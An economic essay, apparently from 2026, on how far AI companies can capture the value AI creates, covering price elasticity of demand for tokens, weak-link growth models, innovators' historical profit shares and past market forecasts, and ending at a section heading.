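Erdil and Barnett point out that computers and laboratory machines have already taken over many research tasks without causing an explosion of discoveries. That is fair evidence about the past, but coding tools that can do most of a programmer's work are very recent. Gains from automation also build up over time. Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that matches a person when it takes over a task is about a third more productive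 than a person ten years later.

AI could also bring the benefits of research sooner. Jones and Summers put the average delay between spending and benefit at about six and a half years, ranging from roughly three years for product development to six for applied research and twenty for basic research. Cutting the average to three years would raise the value of a dollar of research from $9.60 to $11.50. This gain of about a fifth is useful, but AI would add far more if it led to several times as many discoveries.

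### Ideas that get harder to find

Even with no shortage of equipment, each discovery may take more effort than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures American research effort as spending on R&D and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so by this measure each researcher now produces a forty-first as much growth. Research productivity has also fallen in narrower fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year for crop yields,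 and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease.

At the national rate of decline, a tenfold increase in research effort from AI would offset about 45 years of falling productivity. It might offset fewer years if, as Bloom and colleagues suggest may be the case, rapid growth in research itself causes the decline by using up the easier ideas sooner.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They find that American firms now get more patents for a given amount of R&D, and that firms with more new patents still become more productive. The growth that remains after allowing for patents has fallen. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If they are right, AI that produced many more inventions would raise growth less than its makers hope, unless it also helped firms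 bring them to market. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can patent a trivial improvement as easily as an important one.

The value of extra research also depends on how much researchers hinder each other's work. Jones and Summers show that the range of possible values is wide. If past discoveries make new ones much easier, past growth rates imply that adding researchers has little effect, and ten times the effort would produce only 1.7 times as much progress in the first year. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, it would at first produce almost eight times as much. The next dollar of research returns $3.70 in the first case and $9 in the second.

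### Who gained from the discoveries of 2026

AI made several important discoveries in 2026, mostly in fields where experiments are cheap or unnecessary. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, along with a computer-checkable version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

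Mathematicians gained from these proofs, and engineers may later, but nobody can charge them for using a theorem. The nearest thing to a price is the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered since 2000 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The value to mathematics is also uncertain. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that the companies' race to solve famous ones harms the field.

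*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

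The discovery benefits people who would otherwise have trusted HAWK with their money or secrets, perhaps many years from now. They don't know that they benefit and will never pay for it. If HAWK's designers had hired Anthropic to look for weaknesses, they would have paid about $100,000, regardless of how much damage the discovery prevented. If HAWK had already been in use, criminals and spies might have offered much more to keep the attack secret.

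Weather forecasts are closer to an ordinary product. The three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. If the extra day of warning saved 100 lives a year, it would be worth $1 billion a year at $10 million per life. People in a storm's path get the centre's warnings free. Insurers, shipping companies and energy traders might pay for a private forecast, but only for information missing from the public one.

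These results count against one part of Erdil and Barnett's argument. They expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it greatly accelerated science. Instead, AI proved famous conjectures in the same autumn that every model in Epoch AI's own test fell short of the standard for its employees. But a conjecture is a clearly stated problem whose answer others can check, and most research problems are not like that. AI has still not taken over the whole job of a medical scientist, and its discoveries have so far earned little compared with sales of AI to offices.

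### What investors pay for science

A company that automates research can sell its system to other researchers, or use the system itself and sell what it discovers. If it sells the system, customers' research budgets limit its revenue. If it sells discoveries, it can earn much more from a successful product, but it has to pay for the experiments and failures, and usually needs a patent to keep competitors away.

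Investors value new science companies highly. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) counts more than 30,000 "deep science" start-ups founded since 2000 and puts their combined worth at $7.6 trillion, an average of about $250 million each. For investors to earn a 10% return at that valuation, the start-ups would need to make $760 billion a year in profit indefinitely, assuming profits never grew. That is about half of the $1.5 trillion that companies worldwide spent on R&D in 2025. However, the start-ups work on everything from medicines to spacecraft, and few sell automated research.

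Venture capital, which is money invested in young companies, has moved heavily into AI. The Straits Times reports that investors put $510 billion into venture deals in 2025, and AI companies received 53% of it, or about $270 billion. AI's share rose to 77% in the first half of 2026. This money funds AI of every kind, including chatbots and coding tools.

Sales to researchers are harder to find than investment. The customers Anthropic's prospectus gives as examples, such as the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, pay to use a general-purpose model and keep whatever they discover with it.

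The laboratories that might buy automated science also have little new money. The largest corporate spenders raised their R&D spending by 13.9% after inflation in the year to the first half of 2026, according to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026), but most of the growth came from software and computer hardware companies, many of which are developing AI. Life-science firms spent only 2% more, and car and aerospace firms spent less. In 2025, government research budgets fell by 2.7% in OECD countries, after a 3.7% fall the year before, and by 7.8% in the United States. Governments pay for much of the basic research whose results nobody can sell, so these cuts reduce demand for AI in the work whose social value most exceeds its revenue.

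## How falling prices and competition separate value from revenue

Estimates based on wages, such as Anthropic's $40 trillion for knowledge work and Jonas's $40 trillion for robots, multiply the amount of work people do now by what it costs now. But AI would make the work cheaper and people would buy more of it, so sellers' revenue could be much higher or much lower than today's total.

The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which is the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, then

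new quantity / old quantity = p^(−e)

new revenue / old revenue = p × p^(−e) = p^(1 − e)

After a 90% price cut, p is 0.1.

| Elasticity | Quantity sold after a 90% price cut | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10% of the old level |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times the old level |

The bookkeeping example corresponds to the first row, because the price fell by 90% and no new clients came. The AI service would have needed ten times as many clients to earn as much revenue as the human bookkeepers had.

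The elasticity of demand does not stay constant over a very large price cut, because people eventually run out of uses for the product. If 43% of students already have private tuition, for example, the number of tutored students can grow by a factor of at most about 2.3, however cheap tutoring becomes. Programming may be different, since nobody knows how much software the world would want if it cost almost nothing.

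### AI's falling prices and rising revenue

AI prices have fallen fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question.

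Other estimates of the yearly price decline vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, and earlier work by Epoch AI that found declines from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

Meanwhile, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold in 2025, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). It then rose from an annual rate of $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. By late November it was about $151 billion, based on the figures in Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

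Revenue quadrupled in 2025 while prices fell 13-fold. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the formula above gives 13^(e − 1) = 4, so the elasticity e is about 1.5. Price cuts would then increase AI sellers' revenue.

However, this number mostly reflects changes other than price, such as better models and more people learning what they can do. The same calculation for Anthropic alone, using quarterly revenue from Blodget (2026), *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, gives 2.4 for the second quarter of 2026 and 1.6 for the third. Customers' sensitivity to prices is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. If customers would have bought four times as much in 2025 even at unchanged prices, the true elasticity is 1. If they would have bought ten times as much, it is only 0.64, and price cuts reduced revenue.

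AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. The 13-fold fall is in the price of a fixed level of capability, and few large customers stay at the same level.

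Demirer's team also estimated the elasticity more directly, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many suppliers. Several suppliers often run the same open model (one that anyone can download) at different prices, so the researchers could compare sales as those prices changed from day to day. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error that includes values well below 1. The 1.11 estimate is probably too high for the market as a whole, because a supplier that cuts its price takes customers from rivals with an identical product, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper suppliers.

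Two other estimates from OpenRouter data are similar or lower. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, puts the elasticity at almost exactly one. Lisk (2026), a student thesis at New York University, finds an average of 0.78 for groups of similar models. At that elasticity, a 90% price cut reduces revenue by 40%.

One reason for such low numbers may be that tokens are only part of the cost of finished work. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for failed attempts and for the person who checks the result. If a report costs $10 in tokens and $50 to check, a 90% cut in token prices makes the report only 15% cheaper.

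Another reader suspected that prices had fallen partly because investors were subsidising users. Subsidies can explain little of a 13-fold fall in a single year. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together burn more than $30 billion a year, on revenue of about $71 billion. If they had kept all their customers, they could have stopped burning cash by raising prices a little over 40%.

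In the short run, then, AI seems close to the row of the table where revenue doesn't change. The long-run elasticity could well be higher, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, because a company may need years to redesign its work around a cheaper tool. Sellers can therefore reasonably hope that extra sales will make up for price cuts while AI still does little of the world's work.

### When a kind of work becomes free

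That hope weakens as AI takes over more of a job. The extreme case, in which one kind of work becomes unlimited and free, has a simple solution in Jones and Tonetti's model. Output depends on many tasks:

output^ρ = (task 1)^ρ + (task 2)^ρ + …, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative and every task a weak link. In a competitive market, each term divided by output^ρ is that task's income share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it.

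Suppose a task with income share s becomes unlimited. A negative power of an infinitely large number is zero, so its term disappears from the sum and the rest stays as it was:

new output^ρ = (1 − s) × old output^ρ

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between a good and the rest of the economy is 0.5, making that good unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the good's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite free software would make the economy only about 2% larger. Anthropic puts knowledge work at $40 trillion, which is 34% of the world's $118 trillion GDP, so making it unlimited would raise output by about 51%.

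The next table shows what happens on the way there, with σ still at 0.5.

| Amount of knowledge work | World output per year | Spending on knowledge work |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | $118 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 10 times as much | $170 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 100 times as much | $178 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Unlimited | $179 trillion | Zero |

The world gains $60 trillion a year, more than the $40 trillion Anthropic started from, yet the market for knowledge work disappears. Most of the gain comes with the first tenfold increase in knowledge work. After that, more of it adds little because there aren't enough builders, nurses and machines to use it.

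The size of the gain is very uncertain because nobody has measured σ for knowledge work. At σ = 0.2 the gain is 11%, and at σ = 0.8 output rises more than fivefold. Conversable Economist (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That calculation seems to use σ = 0.2. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5, but it is for substitution between machines and workers, which is a different kind of substitution.

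The formula also assumes that the former knowledge workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved into the remaining work and were just as productive there, that work would grow by 51% too, and output would be 2.3 times today's level instead of 1.5 times. This scenario is too optimistic for the first few years because workers need time to retrain, for example from tax lawyer to electrician.

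### Computers as a test

AI's revenue is growing quickly. This is consistent with the model, which implies that spending on a task falls as the task gets cheaper. The AI bookkeeping service's revenue grew from nothing even as total spending on bookkeeping fell by 90%. You and Bye cite an estimate that the market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year, which is half a percent of $40 trillion. AI companies can grow for a long time by taking work from people, even if total spending on that work shrinks.

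Computers have already been through much of this process. Jones shows that their share of American value added has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% since 1985, even as they spread into almost every business. He attributes the steady share to weak links, with prices falling about as fast as use grew.

This supports the sceptics only in part. If computers had kept doing the same tasks, then at σ = 0.5 a thousandfold increase in computing would have cut a 4% share to almost nothing. The share didn't collapse because people kept finding new tasks for computers. If AI took a similar share worldwide, the industry's value added would be $3.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at today's GDP, which is huge but only about a tenth of the value of knowledge work.

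The most important objection is that human-level AI would do more than knowledge work. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. Jones suggests that some work could resist automation for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia through the night. The blog predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

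The logic of this reply is sound. At σ = 0.5, making 90% of the economy free multiplies output by 10, and making 99% free multiplies it by 100. Jones and Tonetti accept this, so the disagreement is about timing. 2030 looks too early for robots because they still have poor manual dexterity.

But the reply is much better news for society than for sellers of AI. Jones notes that weak links are the scarce inputs, and scarce inputs earn high returns. If AI and robots could do every task, the remaining scarce inputs would be land, energy, materials and perhaps chips, and their owners would collect much of the income. An AI company would share in that income only if it owned some of these inputs or had something its rivals couldn't copy.

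### What innovators have kept in the past

For American businesses outside farming since the Second World War, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies kept about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduced, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices.

Nordhaus calculated that innovators capture 2.2% of the present value of their innovations. In his calculation, an innovator at first keeps about 7% of the value it creates, then loses about a fifth of its remaining share each year as others catch up. The result assumes that the innovation stays useful forever and that the discount rate is 9%.

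How long an advantage lasts therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose an AI lab keeps 30% of the value of a new model in the first year, over four times Nordhaus's starting figure, but loses 70% of its share every year. At the same discount rate, it ends up with 3.4% of the total value. Such a rapid loss is plausible for AI. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, and they suggest that labs can charge a premium only briefly before rivals arrive.

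Nordhaus also used his estimate to check whether the prices of internet companies in the 1990s were justified. In his example, the "new economy" makes up 5% of output and its productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year. If its companies kept 90% of the benefit, they would be worth an extra $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2%, as he estimated, they would be worth only about $150 billion more. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blames the bubble on investors who reasoned like an alchemist valuing his future gold at today's price.

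The 2.2% is a poor forecast for any particular company. It is an average over the whole economy and includes improvements that nobody could patent or sell. The data end in 2001, before the rise of the largest internet platforms. The figure also counts only the extra profit from innovation, so a company's revenue can be a much larger share of the value. If unlimited knowledge work added $60 trillion a year to world output, even 2.2% of that would be about $1.3 trillion a year.

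### Few suppliers, many substitutes

AI labs have some advantages that most innovators lacked. Few companies can afford to train the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, The Decoder reports, though this leaves out Google. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Customers also pay much more for closed models, which only their makers and chosen partners can offer. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but still had 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which leaves open models with only about 4% of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues found an even larger price gap, with open models costing about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Either the tests miss something customers value, such as reliability,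 or customers pay extra for a name they trust.

Habit also helps the labs. More than half of the firms in Demirer's data from Microsoft used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it took customers almost one for one from Anthropic's previous model and few from other companies. Lisk found that users are about 15 times more responsive to price changes among open models or among closed models than across the two groups.

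These advantages are less secure than they look. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 quickly took a substantial share from Google and Anthropic. A customer who stays with one model this month may use another company's by next year, especially since marketplaces like OpenRouter make switching easy.

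Open models limit what closed models can charge, even when few people use the open ones. More than 20 suppliers run some of the same open models and compete almost entirely on price and speed. Developers can also copy much of a leading model's ability by training a smaller model to imitate its answers (distillation). Most users don't need the best model, so an imperfect copy is enough for them. On OpenRouter, 90% of tokens came from models well below the top score. Programmers used models close to the best, while people who wanted translations chose much weaker ones.

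The leading labs have also begun to compete more openly on price. In 2025, makers of closed models almost never changed a model's price after releasing it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. OpenAI now charges 25 times as much per token for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the smaller Luna, according to prices listed by the investor Tunguz. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) compares tokens to salt and wheat, which buyers treat as interchangeable, but the comparison fits Luna's market better than Sol's.

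Labs will most likely earn good margins on the newest abilities and very little on older ones. The share of value a lab captures would then depend on how much of the world's work needs the newest model. If human-level AI is good enough for nearly every job, most customers will have no reason to pay more for something better, and the premium could disappear just when the technology becomes most valuable. A lab could avoid this if only one or two companies ever reached that level, or if rivals couldn't get enough chips to serve customers.

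### Who earns the money in 2026

Anthropic paid suppliers nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was 59% of its $16.8 billion revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which leaves out some costs. Anthropic's official accounts show an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

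The labs also share revenue with the cloud companies that sell or host their models. OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, which would be $14 billion a year at the annual revenue rate of $70 billion that Parekh gives. Anthropic shares some of its revenue with Amazon and Google.

Cloud companies also have high costs. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still expects to be short of capacity, according to Tunguz. Smaller cloud companies are at greater risk. Blodget reports that shares in firms such as CoreWeave have collapsed because these firms borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand would keep growing extremely fast.

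Chip makers are in the strongest position. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, kept about 56 cents of every dollar of sales as net profit in its financial year to January 2025. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* points out that every layer of the industry below the one where prices are falling had record revenue in 2026. But profits from a shortage are temporary, because chip buyers will also be able to bargain once there are enough factories and power stations.

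Users have probably gained more than any of these companies, although nobody has measured how much more. If customers would have paid twice the actual price on average, their surplus would equal the industry's revenue, or almost $200 billion a year. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI every day, most of them without paying. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they earn, so their capture share is below zero. Much of that spending goes to training future models, and a lab that stopped training could look very profitable until its rivals overtook it.

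### Adding markets together

An investor who added up the markets in the previous sections would count much of the money several times. Anthropic's $40 trillion figure includes the work of radiologists, private tutors and most researchers. Jonas's $40 trillion figure for robots also includes office workers. Together the two figures come to $80 trillion a year, but the world's workers earn only about $50 trillion.

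Sales along a supply chain also overlap, as SpaceX's markets for AI applications and infrastructure do. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a legal AI service. The service pays an AI lab $60, the lab pays a cloud company $35, and the cloud company pays a chip maker $20.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal AI service | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $35 | $25 |
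| Cloud company | $35 | $20 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $20 | – | $20 |
| Total | $215 | | $100 |

The four companies report $215 of AI revenue, but the customer spent only $100. The value-added column avoids this double counting because it includes each company's contribution only once. Revenue-sharing deals also cause double counting when a lab reports the whole sale and its cloud partner reports its cut.

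Estimates of social value can have the opposite problem, because weak links make each advance more valuable when others happen too. Robot builders, for example, are worth more when there are unlimited architects. If knowledge workers earn $40 trillion and the rest of the world's workers earn $25 trillion, then at σ = 0.5, making only knowledge work unlimited raises world output by 51%, and making only the other work unlimited raises it by 27%. These gains add up to 78%, but making both kinds of work unlimited raises output by 123%.

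### If buyers lose their wages

All of these estimates assume that customers can still afford to buy. Jones points out that work is the main thing most people have to sell. If AI takes away the income from that work, many potential AI customers will have less to spend.

Suppose AI does half of the world's paid work at a tenth of the cost. Workers lose $25 trillion a year in wages, AI sellers receive $2.5 trillion, and employers save the other $22.5 trillion. If employers compete, the savings reach the public through lower prices, and people who still have jobs become richer. If they don't compete, the owners keep the savings as profit. Either way, the people who lost their jobs have much less to spend.

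The effect on AI sales depends on who the customers are. A drug company can pay for AI research out of profits, whatever happens to wages, but a tutoring company that expects $20 a month from each of 1.5 billion pupils depends on their parents having an income. Company owners are also likely to save more of each extra dollar than a laid-off bookkeeper would have, and to spend the rest on different things, such as land.

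Under full automation, labour's share of income goes to zero, according to a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti (Princeton, 2026). People could then buy things only with income from property or money from the government. Jones argues that there would be an enormous amount to share and that rich countries already redistribute a lot, though he expects the transition to be hard. The size of many consumer markets for human-level AI would depend more on tax and welfare policy than on anything an AI company could do.

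## How earlier market forecasts turned out

It is too early to check most of the AI market estimates described so far, but many older forecasts are old enough to check. A total addressable market (TAM) is hard to test because it is a ceiling, so a company can earn far less than its TAM without proving the estimate wrong. One can still ask whether the company could ever have come close, and whether forecasts for a particular year came true.

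### Expert systems and early robots

Expert systems were the most fashionable kind of AI in the 1980s. These programs apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, for example to decide whether a bank should grant a loan. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) forecast that sales of AI software and services would rise from $65 million in 1984 to $885 million in 1990, with expert-system applications accounting for just over half of the 1990 total. Later in the decade, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues expected the expert-systems industry to grow by more than 30% a year well into the 1990s.

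The market did not grow as predicted. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who followed these companies at the time recalls that the business never became very large and that the sellers didn't prosper much. A precise comparison with INPUT's $885 million is difficult because the meaning of "AI" kept changing. KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* describes a later forecast that put the world AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002, but that forecast also counted decision-support systems and neural networks. Successful products could also drop out of the count. In Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), people in the industry said they stopped calling a program AI once it worked.

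INPUT forecast growth of 50% a year even though it had seen some of the obstacles. Software that only a few people in a company would use could cost $80,000, plus $30,000 for a single user's workstation, and too few specialists could turn an expert's knowledge into rules. Phillips later found that the sellers had misjudged their customers, who often lacked the skills to use the tools and were moving to cheap personal computers. But early buyers had a real need for help with credit decisions, airline pricing and equipment maintenance, and companies later tried other kinds of software for some of the same work.

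Industrial robots also sold more slowly than enthusiasts expected. American carmakers bought heavily and then cut their orders in the second half of the 1980s. Westinghouse bought Unimation, the pioneer of factory robots, and sold it before the decade ended. The enthusiasts were right that companies would want robots, and Amazon alone now has more than a million, but they misjudged when this would happen and often who would profit.

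### Uber and WeWork

Uber (2019) based the $5.7 trillion market estimate in its prospectus on all the miles people travel by car or public transport in 175 countries. Its totals imply the prices per mile below.

7.5 trillion car miles × $0.63 ≈ $4.7 trillion

4.4 trillion public-transport miles × $0.23 ≈ $1.0 trillion

Another 20 countries, where Uber only owned stakes in other companies, would have brought the total to about $6.2 trillion.

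These prices were far below Uber's own. In 2018 its passengers paid $41.5 billion to travel about 26 billion miles, or $1.60 a mile. To match the price it assumed for car miles, Uber would have had to cut its fares by 60% while still paying drivers. Most of each fare goes to the driver, and Uber's revenue from rides was $9.2 billion, or 22% of what passengers paid. At that rate, winning every mile in the $5.7 trillion market would have brought Uber about $1.3 trillion in revenue.

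Investors could value Uber highly without accepting its estimate of the market. Morningstar's *Uber's IPO Looks Attractive* estimated a market of $650 billion by 2022, about a ninth of Uber's figure, but still valued the company at $110 billion.

WeWork, which rents out shared offices, filed its prospectus the same year. The company multiplied 255 million potential members in 280 cities by its average annual revenue per member, about $6,300, to estimate a market of $1.6 trillion. Wolf Street's *In Hilarious IPO Filing, WeWork Dreams of $3 Trillion in Revenue* (2019) mocks a second estimate in the filing, $3 trillion, which works out at about $11,800 per person and is apparently based on what employers pay for ordinary offices.

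At the time, WeWork had 527,000 members, or 0.2% of its potential membership, according to Axios' *WeWork files for long-awaited IPO*. In 2018 it had lost $1.6 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion (Mingtiandi's *WeWork Files IPO Prospectus*). A larger market would not solve the problem of losing almost 90 cents per dollar of revenue. WeWork withdrew the filing, listed its shares in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

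### Amazon

Amazon's *Amendment No. 5 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997) describes only the book market, which had worldwide sales of $82 billion in 1996 and was forecast to reach $90 billion in 2000. Amazon's own sales in 1996 were $15.7 million. In the Los Angeles Times' *Net Bookshop Amazon.com Files to Sell 2.5 Million Shares in IPO*, an analyst said that there weren't many barriers to entering the business and that it would come down to price and speed of delivery.

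| Company | Market in the prospectus | Revenue the year before | Later revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $5.7 trillion | $11.3 billion | $44 billion (2024) |
| WeWork | $1.6 trillion | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion (2022) |
| Amazon | $82 billion | $15.7 million | $638 billion (2024) |

Uber became a large and profitable company, but its revenue, even including food delivery and freight, is still less than 1% of the market it described. It claimed another $6.6 trillion market for those two businesses. Amazon's revenue is almost eight times its original market. The forecast for books may well have been accurate, but Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote to shareholders that the cloud business, the Prime subscription and the marketplace for other sellers "weren't even ideas" in 1997. By the end of 2020 the cloud business alone was bringing in $50 billion a year.

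SpaceX and Anthropic can't easily make Amazon's mistake, because they already count so much of the economy in their market forecasts. They are more likely to make Uber's mistake of counting work that customers would not buy at the seller's price.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), the public and Todd himself. Many came from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

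| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annual revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
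| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

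Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were low partly because he expected a recent speed-up in AI progress to fade.

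Todd's conclusion that almost everyone was too slow is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were close to the outcome. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts covered a shorter period than most of Todd's.

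Revenue was also easier to overestimate than test scores. Todd's own median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he concedes may be too high. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $151 billion by late November. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of slow economic effects have therefore held up despite fast technical progress, at least over 18 months.

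### PwC's $15.7 trillion

PwC's 2017 report *Sizing the prize* estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world GDP in 2030, making it 14% larger than it would otherwise be. This is one of the most widely quoted long-range figures for AI.

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. PwC first estimated how much AI would raise workers' productivity, using statistical data and its earlier study of which jobs machines could take over. Its AI specialists then scored products on how much AI could improve their quality, tailor them to each buyer or save the buyer time. Finally, PwC fed these results and an assumed pace of adoption into a model of the world economy in which companies, households and governments respond to one another.

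In PwC's model, world GDP grows from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without new AI, or about 3% a year. With AI, it grows about 4% a year. More than half of the gain in 2030 comes from people buying better products, although PwC found quality improvements the hardest part to quantify. PwC also tested three less favourable assumptions. All three reduced the estimate, so the headline figure is at the top of PwC's range. The lowest estimate, $11.2 trillion, assumed that adoption would take ten years longer.

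PwC's estimate will be almost impossible to check, even in 2030, because statisticians can't observe what GDP would have been without AI. The figures so far illustrate the difficulty. World GDP was $118 trillion in 2025, already more than PwC expected for 2030 without new AI, but much of that is inflation. If prices rose by about 30% after 2016, the 2025 figure is about $91 trillion in 2016 dollars, below the $98 trillion or so that PwC's growth rate without AI implies for that year.

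Taken literally, this would mean the world is poorer than PwC expected it to be even without new AI. But the pandemic, wars and exchange-rate changes all affected the total, and AI may still have added to it. PwC warned that such shocks could hide AI's effect. It also found it hard to say how much of the gain was additional, because its projection without new AI continued past trends that already included some AI. If its estimate of ordinary growth was wrong by one percentage point a year, the error by 2030 would be as large as AI's entire projected contribution.

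PwC quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that in 2018 AI tools would save half a billion people two hours a day. Eight years later, PayPal's sales staff save only 45 minutes a week with Claude, according to an example that Anthropic chose for its prospectus.

### Who publishes the forecasts

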